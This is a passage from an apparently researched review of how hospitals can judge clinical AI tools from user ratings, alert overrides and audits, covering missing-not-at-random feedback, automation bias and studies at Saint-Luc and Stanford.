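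Across all departments, physicians rejected 33% of responses and registered nurses 32%, so the cardiology figures do not reflect a general divide between doctors and nurses. Nurse practitioners rejected 17%. Among the common roles, patient flow coordinators, who help organise admissions and transfers, had the highest rejection rate, at 69%. Users also rejected more responses from GPT-4o mini (47%) than from GPT-4.1 mini (26%). The newer model may well have given better answers, but these rates are not adjusted for who used each model or what they asked.

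The people who rate the tool are also unrepresentative of its users. Residents used it often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated a much larger share of their interactions. The 878 responses include 189 ratings from registered nurses and only 21 from residents. Primary care departments and inpatient units also rated more often than average. If residents rated more often, the overall rejection rate could change even if the answers stayed the same.

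### Predicting rejections and predicting errors

Unell and colleagues' classifier predicted rejections almost as well without the text of the user's question. When the researchers removed the text and kept only the user's role, the department and the language model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.719 to 0.715. The department alone gave 0.661, which was better than the question alone.

A classifier like this cannot reliably predict errors because it was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than on answers checked for accuracy. Suppose a physician and a nurse practitioner in cardiology ask the same question about the same patient and receive the same summary. The classifier may correctly predict that the physician will reject it and the nurse practitioner will accept it. But if the summary omits the patient's pacemaker, both clinicians receive the same error. The classifier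 also makes its prediction before the summary is generated, so it cannot detect the omission.

The paper proposes using the predictions either to withhold responses that users would probably reject or to trigger extra checks. At its strictest setting, the classifier marked 25 responses, 22 of which users had rejected, but it missed another 146 rejections. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but marked 415 of the 427 responses in the test, so a hospital using it to trigger extra checks would be checking almost every response.

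Using predicted rejections to decide where to look for errors could also misdirect reviewers. They would spend most of their time on departments that reject many outputs and little on those that accept nearly everything, where errors may go unnoticed.

Unell and colleagues argue that standard tests of medical AI concentrate on correctness and neglect whether the person who asked can use the answer. Regulators have approved hundreds of machine learning tools, yet few have become part of routine care, and users abandon tools they distrust or find irrelevant. Clinicians also lose time checking poor answers. Ratings are scarce, but unlike exam questions, they come from users doing real work.

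Case managers rejected 17 of the 26 responses they rated. It would be a mistake to count those rejections as 17 errors, but they are a good reason to measure acceptance as well as correctness. Even if all 17 responses were accurate, the tool apparently wasn't giving these users what they needed, and a hospital could ask them what was missing.

### Why clinicians reject correct outputs

Clinicians often already know about the problem an alert describes. One of the most common reasons for overriding an allergy alert is that the patient has taken the drug without trouble since the allergy was recorded. In intensive care, clinicians gave a reason for 504 of their interaction overrides, and for 342 of these it was "Will monitor". In those cases they planned to give both drugs and watch the patient, and did not dispute the interaction.

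A stated intention does not show that anyone acted on it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the reasons clinicians could choose were statements that they would do something later, such as reduce a dose or order a blood test. Choosing the reason does not place the order, so the clinician has to remember to do it. Clinicians could also choose reasons that left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the reason given.

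Some outputs are accurate but irrelevant to the patient. Among 170 intensive care alerts about acute kidney injury, 88 concerned patients whose kidneys were already recovering. Others warned about the kidney function of patients on dialysis, whose doctors almost certainly knew about the problem. Reviewers may count these alerts as wrong if their criteria require an alert to be useful and not just factually accurate.

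Doctors also reject some alerts because of timing. When a doctor switches a patient from one blood thinner to another, the order for the first may still look active while the doctor enters the second. An alert then interrupts the doctor with a warning about giving both, although the doctor is already stopping the first. Giving both would be dangerous, so the warning would be valuable if the doctor had forgotten to cancel the first drug.

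Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts may also start dismissing them without reading them, including the ones that matter, a problem called *alert fatigue*. The intensive care hospital's results after it moved to the commercial system are consistent with this. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode certain types significantly more often. But the new alerts were also less specific, and they appeared when the doctor signed the order instead of when they began it. These changes would lead even doctors who read every alert to override more of them, so the increase doesn't show that fatigue was the cause.

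Fatigue seems not to have affected all alerts at the same hospital equally. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, compared with 97% of kidney alerts, perhaps because they had learned which alerts deserved attention. Reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides of the older-patient alerts inappropriate, so even when rejections were rare, most did not point to errors in the alerts.

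There is limited evidence that removing useless alerts makes clinicians pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders accepted fewer of them, which fits the idea but does not prove it. Either way, a hospital has good reason to remove alerts that are never relevant.

Users' style preferences and roles influence rejections most when the tool writes text. A radiologist may reject a correct phrase because she would word it differently, and a case manager may reject an accurate medical history because the task was to arrange a discharge. Such rejections are useful to the tool's designers, but counting them as errors would penalise the tool for answers that another user might have accepted.

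### Using complaints to find faults

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides (2018)* examines whether a rejection is more reliable when the clinician says the output was wrong. Clinicians in intensive care could choose "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding an alert. They chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever used it.

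Reviewers checked 93 of these overrides and judged 61 appropriate. They agreed with the clinician in 40 of 48 allergy cases and 21 of 30 dose cases, but in none of the 15 drug interaction cases. Most of those 15 alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, and the interactions were real. The reviewers counted any risk of harm, however rare. A doctor with the patient on a heart monitor may have used "inaccurate" to mean that the warning was unnecessary.

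Even so, the reviewers found faults that a hospital could fix. In one case, a patient's heparin allergy entry also included normal saline, so an alert fired when someone ordered saline with potassium. In another, staff had recorded a seafood reaction as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Some dose alerts did not account for dialysis. Clinicians had noticed the false allergy alerts but corrected only one of the allergy entries while the patients were in intensive care, so the others could set off the same alert at the next order.

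Free-text comments can give investigators more information. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* covers 623,270 comments that users typed while overriding alerts and 2,639 that they submitted through feedback links. Every night, a program runs the previous day's override comments through the Cranky Comment Algorithm. Staff read the results each working day, and when a comment raises a new problem, they open the patient's chart and test the alert's rules. Feedback comments go to the team immediately and are more likely to describe something that needs changing, because users know that the link is for feedback.

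A single frown without a comment was of little use, because the team could not tell whether the user objected to the alert or disliked the health record in general. A burst of frowns about one alert is more informative. The team received frowns about the faulty antidepressant alert well before reports came through the IT help desk.

The researchers also classified a random sample of 100 feedback comments and 100 override comments. The most common complaints were that an alert had fired inappropriately or had not given enough information for a decision. The next most common was that an alert had reached the wrong person, such as a consultant who was not in charge of the patient's care. A rejection rate would not separate these problems, although the first may require a change to the alert's rules, the second clearer wording and the third a different list of recipients.

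A single comment can reveal a problem with an alert if someone follows it up. One alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" whenever that entry was missing. A user at a small community hospital wrote that the alert was unhelpful, and the staff who followed up learned that the hospital was too small to assign patients to primary teams. The alert had been firing there for every patient. With the support of the hospital's leaders, the staff switched it off at that site. The overrides from one small hospital might never have stood out in figures for the whole health system.

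The teams at the two health systems did not formally record what kind of malfunction, if any, caused each comment. Their experience shows that staff can find faults by reading complaints, but not how many complaints they must read to find one.

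## What skips and missing ratings can and cannot show

Most outputs receive neither a complaint nor a thumbs-up. Suppose a chart-summary tool shows a nurse a new patient's history, and the log records no response from her. She may not have looked at the summary, or she may have ignored it. She may have read it, found what she needed and gone to see the patient, or she may have spotted a mistake and turned to the original notes. A call bell may have interrupted her, or a colleague may already have told her the history at handover.

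Some of these leave traces in a detailed log:

| What happened | Possible trace | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The output stayed outside the visible part of the screen | Whether the user looked at an output that was visible |
| Seen and ignored | Very short display time, no scrolling | Whether a glance was enough |
| Read and used | Copied text; a matching order soon afterwards | Whether the user would have done the same anyway |
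| Judged wrong | A contrary order; the same question in other words | Whether the output was wrong or just unhelpful |
| Interrupted | A switch to another patient's chart; a timeout | Whether the user had finished reading |
| Handled elsewhere | An earlier order or note by a colleague | Anything people settled by phone or in person |

Display time is better at ruling out reading than at proving it. Nobody reads a page of text in half a second, but a summary left open for ten minutes may be on an unattended screen. Scrolling shows that the user reached the lower part of the text. Copying is stronger evidence of use, although a doctor may copy a sentence to correct it. Opening the original notes is especially hard to interpret, because users may be checking a good summary or replacing a bad one.

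Interface design can make it easier to record what users have seen. Asta, a research assistant for scientists, produces reports whose sections show only a one-sentence summary until the user opens them. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) can therefore count which sections users expanded and which citations they checked. A hospital could build a chart summary the same way, but the extra click would take clinicians time, and some would read only the one-sentence summary.

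Libraries face a similar problem with electronic books. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026), in *Retrievable but Unencountered*, cite a Turkish university where 33,162 of the 35,624 titles available to users recorded no use. A title with no recorded use may never have appeared on anyone's screen, or may have appeared without being noticed. A reader may also have noticed it and chosen something else, or used it through a channel that the library does not log. Only a reader who noticed the book and passed it over has expressed a preference. If the library then drops the unused titles or ranks them lower, even fewer people will see them. A hospital could make the same mistake by switching off a risk score because nobody responds to it, when most staff have hidden the column that shows it.

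### The Saint-Luc chatbot

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an LLM chatbot into its electronic health record and piloted it for one month with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, lists every rating from the pilot. The physicians rated 47 of the 815 responses they could have rated (5.8%), giving 25 thumbs-up and 22 thumbs-down.

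Griot and colleagues offer four explanations for the missing ratings. Physicians on busy wards had little time, and the chatbot let them continue without rating answers. They had little incentive to rate an answer that was merely good enough, and choosing a reason or writing a comment took extra steps. These explanations are plausible, but they leave out physicians who did not notice that an answer was wrong and would also have left it unrated.

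Hallucinations and factual mistakes were rare among the reasons physicians gave for a thumbs-down. The paper concludes that these errors were rare, but the thumbs-down reasons are weak evidence about the 768 responses without a rating. Physicians used the chatbot to draft notes in 73 conversations and gave no feedback on any of them, so judging by complaints alone would make note writing look like the chatbot's safest use.

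Even the ratings physicians do give need interpretation. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer about an eye operation and then commented that it was inaccurate. According to a letter in the record, the surgeon had operated on two different muscles of the right eye, but the chatbot attributed both procedures to the same muscle. Another physician gave a thumbs-down for hallucination because the chatbot mentioned that palliative care was under consideration. The notes did not contain this, but the physician added that it was true.

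Saint-Luc then opened the chatbot to physicians, nurses and students across the hospital. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations and rated less than 1% of responses, leaving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and gave more feedback because they knew they were part of a study. The fall in feedback therefore doesn't show that the chatbot got better or worse, and neither does the small drop in the share of positive ratings, from 53% to 47%.

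After the pilot, they proposed logging implicit signals, such as the time until the user's next question, to supplement the scarce ratings. These signals are easy to collect and cover far more conversations, but they are ambiguous. A physician who asks another question after ten seconds may have received a clear answer, or may have seen at once that the answer was useless. A ten-minute gap may mean careful reading or a trip to the bedside. The wording of the next question would help separate some of these cases, since a user who repeats a question was probably dissatisfied with the first answer. But these signals would not reveal a wrong dose that the physician believed, because that physician would move on as quickly as one who had received the right dose.

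Asta's users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of reports, so Haddad and colleagues used clicks on links to papers as their main measure of success. They chose clicks because users who clicked were more likely to return. This supports using clicks as a measure of satisfaction, but it does not test whether the reports were accurate. Saint-Luc would have to compare the time to the next question with expert labels before using it as a measure of accuracy. Griot and colleagues later proposed a method that does not depend on what users do, which is to sample conversations at random and use automated checks to look for unsafe answers.

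### Ratings that are missing not at random

If users chose at random which outputs to rate, missing ratings would do little harm, because a few hundred ratings would give a fair picture of all users' opinions. Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random*. Data are *missing at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. For example, if nurses rate more often than doctors but each group is equally likely to rate good and bad answers, an analyst can correct for the difference by weighting the groups. Data are *missing not at random* if, even after accounting for what the analyst can observe, the chance depends on the missing value itself, for example because users mainly rate the answers that annoy them.

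In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this on Yahoo's online radio service. Of 5,400 listeners surveyed, about 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers also asked each listener to rate ten randomly chosen songs. High ratings were many times rarer among these than among the songs the same people had rated in ordinary use. When a listener had rated the same song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the gap came largely from which songs got rated, not from a change of taste.

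Clinicians may behave differently from radio listeners, but the explanations from Saint-Luc suggest a similar pattern, in which clinicians rate answers that are conspicuously bad or unusually helpful and leave the rest unrated.

Clicks have a further complication, because a user can only click on something that has appeared. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, model this for services that recommend songs or films. In their model, a user clicks on an item if the user has been exposed to it and it is relevant to them:

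P(click) = *θ* · *γ*

Here *θ* is the probability of exposure and *γ* the probability that the item is relevant. Suppose a service shows one song to 80% of its users, and 25% of users would like it. It shows another song to only 10%, although 60% would like it. The first song gets clicks from 20% of users and the second from 6%, so the first looks more than three times as good even though fewer users would like it. Dividing each click rate by the exposure probability, known as the *propensity*, recovers the 25% and 60% who would like each song. Saito and colleagues use the same idea to train a recommender, giving more weight to clicks on items that few people see.

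A clinical rating requires one more step, because a user who reads an output and objects to it must also click. If physicians read half of all summaries, object to 20% of those and click 5% of the time when they object, the log will contain rejections for 0.5% of summaries. The rate will be the same if they read every summary, object to 1% and click half the time when they object. To correct its ratings, a hospital would need to know how often users read and how often they click when they object, and it would have to rely on several assumptions.

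The first assumption is that analysts interpret clicks correctly. In Saito and colleagues' model, users click only on relevant items. The equivalent rule for ratings is that users give a thumbs-up only to correct answers, but one user gave a thumbs-up to the wrong description of an eye operation.

Weighting also requires every user to have some chance of responding to every output. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines feedback on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. At the University of California, San Francisco, 470 physicians used one such product in 50,123 encounters and sent written feedback on 467 of them (0.93%). The feedback came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 of the entries. The other 415 physicians wrote nothing. Some might have written eventually, but weighting other people's comments can't reveal the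 opinion of a physician who never gives feedback. Weighting also can't fix the mix of topics. About 17% of the safety-related feedback concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so much of it, and Dai and colleagues warn against concluding that the software was especially bad at sleep medicine.

The correction also requires exposure to be unrelated to relevance after accounting for the user and the item. This is doubtful in a hospital. Doctors may open the details behind a sepsis score only when it seems out of line with the patient's condition, and the scores they examine would then differ from those they don't.

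Finally, the analyst has to know the propensities, which Saito and colleagues estimated from each song's popularity. *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022) calls estimating them the critical issue and objects that popularity cannot account for the recommender's choices about what to show. The clinical equivalent would be to use how often a department rates its summaries to estimate how often it reads them. That fails because a department that rates few summaries may be ignoring the tool or may be content with it.

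A hospital can do somewhat better by recording which outputs were visible, or by requesting feedback on outputs chosen at random with known probabilities. It still won't know why some people ignore the request. And if an output is very unlikely to get a response, any response it does get is weighted heavily. A rating from someone who rates 1% of answers would count as a hundred answers, so one accidental click could distort the result. Saito and colleagues limit the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

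Testing the correction on real data required a test set in which people had rated randomly chosen songs. For a clinical tool, the nearest equivalent is an audit sample. It needs expert labels because even a perfect correction of the ratings would only recover what all users thought of the outputs, including wrong outputs they believed.

### How little a small share of ratings settles

Suppose users rate 1.6% of interactions, as in the chat tool that Unell and colleagues studied, and 39% of those ratings are rejections. What share of all answers would users have rejected if they had rated every one?

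Users rated 1.6% of interactions and rejected 39% of those, so recorded rejections make up 0.6% of all interactions. If users would have accepted every unrated answer, the overall rejection rate would also be 0.6%. If they would have rejected every unrated answer, it would be 0.6% plus the unrated 98.4%, or 99%. Without an assumption about the users who gave no rating, the overall rate could be anywhere between these two figures.

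The result depends on how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating:

| Assumption about the missing ratings | Share users would have rejected |
|---|---|
| Users would have accepted every unrated answer | 0.6% |
| Dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate | 6% |
| Dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate | 18% |
| Both are equally likely to rate | 39% |
| Satisfied users are three times as likely to rate | 66% |
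| Users would have rejected every unrated answer | 99% |

The extreme rows are unrealistic, but the middle rows are plausible, and we can't tell from the ratings which of them is right. Quoting 39% as the rejection rate means choosing the row in which both groups are equally likely to rate.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind barely helps. If the share of rated answers doubled to 3.2% and 39% were still rejections, the share of all answers that users would reject could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 98%. Suppose the hospital instead picked 200 answers at random and pressed the users for a verdict until 160 had replied, 32 of them with a rejection. The share of rejections among the 200 would lie between 16% and 36%, before allowing for sampling error. The hospital would learn more from these 160 replies than from thousands of voluntary ratings, because a much smaller share of the answers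 would lack a verdict.

These limits apply to users' opinions and not to the error rate.

### Incident reports and chart review

Hospitals have a similar problem counting adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. They rely mainly on voluntary reports from staff. Researchers can test how complete these reports are by reviewing patients' records, often with a *trigger tool*. With this tool, reviewers search each record for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion. When they find one, they examine the record more closely to decide whether an adverse event occurred.

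*Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues, which concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the adverse events found by the trigger-based approach. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* gives a range of 2% to 8%. At 4%, a hospital where reviewers would find 100 adverse events receives about four voluntary reports. If a safety campaign doubled that to eight, the hospital would appear twice as dangerous even though no more patients had been harmed.

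How reviewers choose records matters as much as the triggers. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 randomly selected records every month for four years at a 650-bed hospital and compared the results with voluntary reports. Because they drew the records at random, an event could enter the count even if nobody had reported it. Reviewing 20 records a month is also manageable, and it adds up to 960 over four years.

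Chart review is also imperfect, because reviewers sometimes disagree and can't find an injury that nobody documented. Published rates of adverse events vary widely, which Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) set out to explain in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes that one method may miss an event that another finds. The 4% is therefore measured against what reviewers found, which may be less than all the harm that occurred. This is a reason to keep collecting reports alongside the reviews, as Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025) did in four internal medicine units in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*.

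The percentages do not apply to AI tools. A thumbs-down takes less effort than an incident report, so staff may flag a larger share of the problems they notice. But a clinician who corrects a drafted note before signing it has already solved the immediate problem and has little reason to tell anyone. Dai and colleagues make this point about AI scribes and warn that a lack of feedback does not mean there are no safety concerns.

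### Asking specific questions

A hospital can learn more by asking users about particular kinds of error than by waiting for them to leave a rating. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 of MedAgentBrief, an LLM tool that drafts a summary of a patient's stay. Every morning, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts for their patients by email. The researchers asked them whether a draft contained inaccuracies, omissions or hallucinations (invented statements), and how much harm it could do if left unedited.

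Physicians using the Stanford form gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and judged 88 of the summaries to have no potential for harm. In Saint-Luc's pilot, physicians marked an omission in 6 of 815 responses. The Stanford form asked about omissions directly, while physicians at Saint-Luc had to decide to report any they noticed. The tools and tasks also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of asking.

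Even with the form, physicians gave feedback on only 100 of the pilot's 384 discharge summaries. They gave it on 88 of the 219 summaries whose AI text they used (40%) but on only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). The unused summaries may have been worse, or the physicians may have been too busy to open them. If physicians had given feedback on all 384 summaries, they could have reported omissions in anywhere from 6.5% to 80% of them, depending on their answers for the other 284.

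Physicians also can't report what they don't notice. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author of the study, found the summaries especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One summary drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which the next doctors needed to know about. Summaries save the most reading for patients like these, but a physician who has only just met them is also least able to tell from memory that something is missing.

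The low figure for hallucinations may partly reflect how hard they are to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, in which 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries, also found more reports of missing or confusing information than of hallucinations. Omissions may well be more common, but a physician who knows the patient can also notice a missing diagnosis without opening the chart, while a plausible invented detail may go unnoticed unless someone checks the notes. In one of those summaries, the AI had changed the narrowing of a patient's heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could affect treatment.

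Users' judgements of severity need checking too. At Stanford, a physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary mentioned that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day course of treatment was complete and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk. To find harmful summaries that physicians had rated harmless, reviewers would need to examine the ones with harmless ratings as well.

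## Why accepted outputs still need checking

Clinicians accept some wrong outputs, and when a tool is usually right, they have little reason to look for its errors. Accepted outputs therefore still need checking, even though an acceptance seems like firmer evidence than a missing rating because the clinician has at least responded to the output.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation. The tendency may not be specific to automated advice. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or to a human expert.

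If a drafted discharge summary says that a patient takes 10 mg of a blood pressure drug but the notes say 5 mg, the sentence won't look odd, because doctors prescribe both doses every day. To catch the error, the doctor has to compare the draft with the medication list, and she has no more reason to check the dose than any other fact in the draft. Checking everything takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, fifteen drafts would take more than an hour.

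If the draft leaves out the drug, the doctor has no sentence to check. To catch the omission, the doctor has to remember the drug or reread the chart, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

### Wrong answers with convincing citations

One safeguard is to show the sources behind an answer so that the reader can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, an LLM tool that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

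Across 736 pairs of decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

According to the paper's counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those 92, the physician had started with the right answer, but gave it up in 17. Physicians kept the right answer far more often when no cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when at least one did (8 of 23).

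The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a cited passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation.

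If a log had counted every final answer that matched CORA's as an acceptance, it would have contained 577 right answers and between 17 and 61 wrong ones, so between 3% and 10% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. This assumes that the 17 physicians who gave up a right answer adopted CORA's. The range is wide because the paper does not report which wrong option physicians chose when both they and CORA were wrong from the start. In the study of eardrum images, about 4% of the diagnoses that doctors adopted on the AI's advice were wrong. Reviewers who looked only at rejections would have seen none of these errors, though they would have read 67 right answers of CORA's that physicians had turned down.

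The result about citations is based on 48 decisions. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so passages may have looked most convincing on the questions where physicians were least sure. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. The physicians also had to rate every passage before they could continue, which is more checking than a busy clinic would require.

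### Training and experience

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and took part between June and August 2025, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

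Each physician worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model. One group had access to its unmodified suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. It also reports a difference of 14 percentage points, which may be an adjusted estimate because the two averages are 11.6 points apart.

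Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the altered cases was about 23 points.

Training did not fully protect the physicians in this trial. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

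Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly from wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real product, the error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often they follow it in practice.

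In a second mammography study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. In a hospital, a reader who missed the same cancer as the AI would appear to agree with the AI. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors.

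Clinicians may also become worse at noticing errors the longer they use a tool. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths, then compared colonoscopies performed without it before and after the change. Doctors found adenomas, which can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. This three-month before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients. If the effect is real, a rising acceptance rate could partly reflect clinicians getting worse at noticing errors.

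Even widespread adoption by hospitals is weak evidence of accuracy. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial risk score, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so using 38,455 hospital stays, it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians see such a score for one patient at a time, so they can't judge how it performs across a whole hospital.

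### When clinicians catch the errors

Clinicians do catch many errors. The physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answers almost always resisted them. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a signed note that still contains a significant error looks like any other signed note in the log.

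Clinicians seem to treat drafted replies to patients with some suspicion too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, including pilots in working clinics. In those pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing before being sent. Researchers often measure this editing by how much of the text changed.

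A doctor can edit a draft without correcting its errors. For example, they may shorten a long reply and make it friendlier without noticing that it recommends the wrong interval before a blood test. Another doctor may change a single digit and remove the only dangerous error. A hospital that measured error by the amount of editing would wrongly rank the first draft as worse than the second.

The way a tool presents its advice can make errors easier to catch. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received diagnostic advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate.

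This seems to conflict with the CORA result, where extra evidence sometimes persuaded physicians to abandon the right answer. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can check each step against the image, while a cited passage contains nothing about the patient. Sánchez is more sceptical of explanations in general, warning that a persuasive one may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

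### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, a chat window inside the health record where clinicians can ask questions about a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports both what users thought of its responses and what an automated check found in them. After a pilot with 150 users, Stanford opened the tool in September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. New users had to watch a training video that stressed verifying responses before relying on them. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users ran about 23,000 sessions.

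Roughly 5% of users gave any feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. The share of thumbs-up ratings varied by task:

| Task | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Summarising a patient's history | 72.6% |
| Reviewing cancer history | 74.2% |
| Reviewing heart history | 80.0% |
| Writing notes for team meetings | 91.7% |
| Identifying barriers to discharge | 95.6% |

Ratings varied even with the phrasing of the request. When users asked for a patient's history as a question, 77.3% of ratings were positive, compared with 67.3% when they told the tool to summarise it. The two phrasings may have produced different responses, or they may have come from different users.

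Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries for errors, drawn from a 10% sample of the conversations from September to December. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each summary with passages from the patient's record and listed the claims that the passages did not support. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted the record, and 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in it. About half of the summaries contained at least two unsupported claims.

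An earlier check of 447 summaries from the pilot found an average of 2.49 errors per summary. Human reviewers found that most of these errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, or who had done something. Other summaries got the overall plan wrong, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A reader who doesn't already know the patient could easily miss such errors.

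The 72.6% and the 2.33 come from different sets of outputs, so they don't show that users approve of summaries full of errors. A small group of users chose which responses to rate, while the automated check covered a sample of all conversations. The summaries that received a thumbs-up may have contained fewer unsupported claims than the rest.

The 2.33 is also an automated count. The paper doesn't report how often clinicians agreed with the model's verdicts. The model may have marked true claims as unsupported because it wasn't given the passages that supported them, and it may have missed real errors. Since the model checked only what the summaries stated, a summary with no unsupported claims could still have left out the patient's most important diagnosis.

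The count also does not reflect severity. A note attributed to the wrong author and a dangerous dose error each count as one unsupported claim. The model was instructed to rate the harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues do not publish those ratings. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper how many of the 719 summaries expert reviewers would judge to be wrong outputs.

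Still, the check gave Stanford reasons to investigate, which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have done. A more informative comparison would use the same summaries for both measures. Stanford could ask clinicians to review a sample from each rating group, without seeing the ratings, and count the serious errors in each.

Shah and colleagues expect that users may verify less as they get used to the tool, and they recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. They also plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record, which would let a doctor check a dose in seconds. But if doctors start treating the presence of a link as proof, as some physicians apparently did with CORA's citations, they could accept more outputs while checking less. Recording whether users follow the links would help Stanford distinguish outputs that were checked before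 being accepted from those that weren't.

### Reviews of medical chatbots

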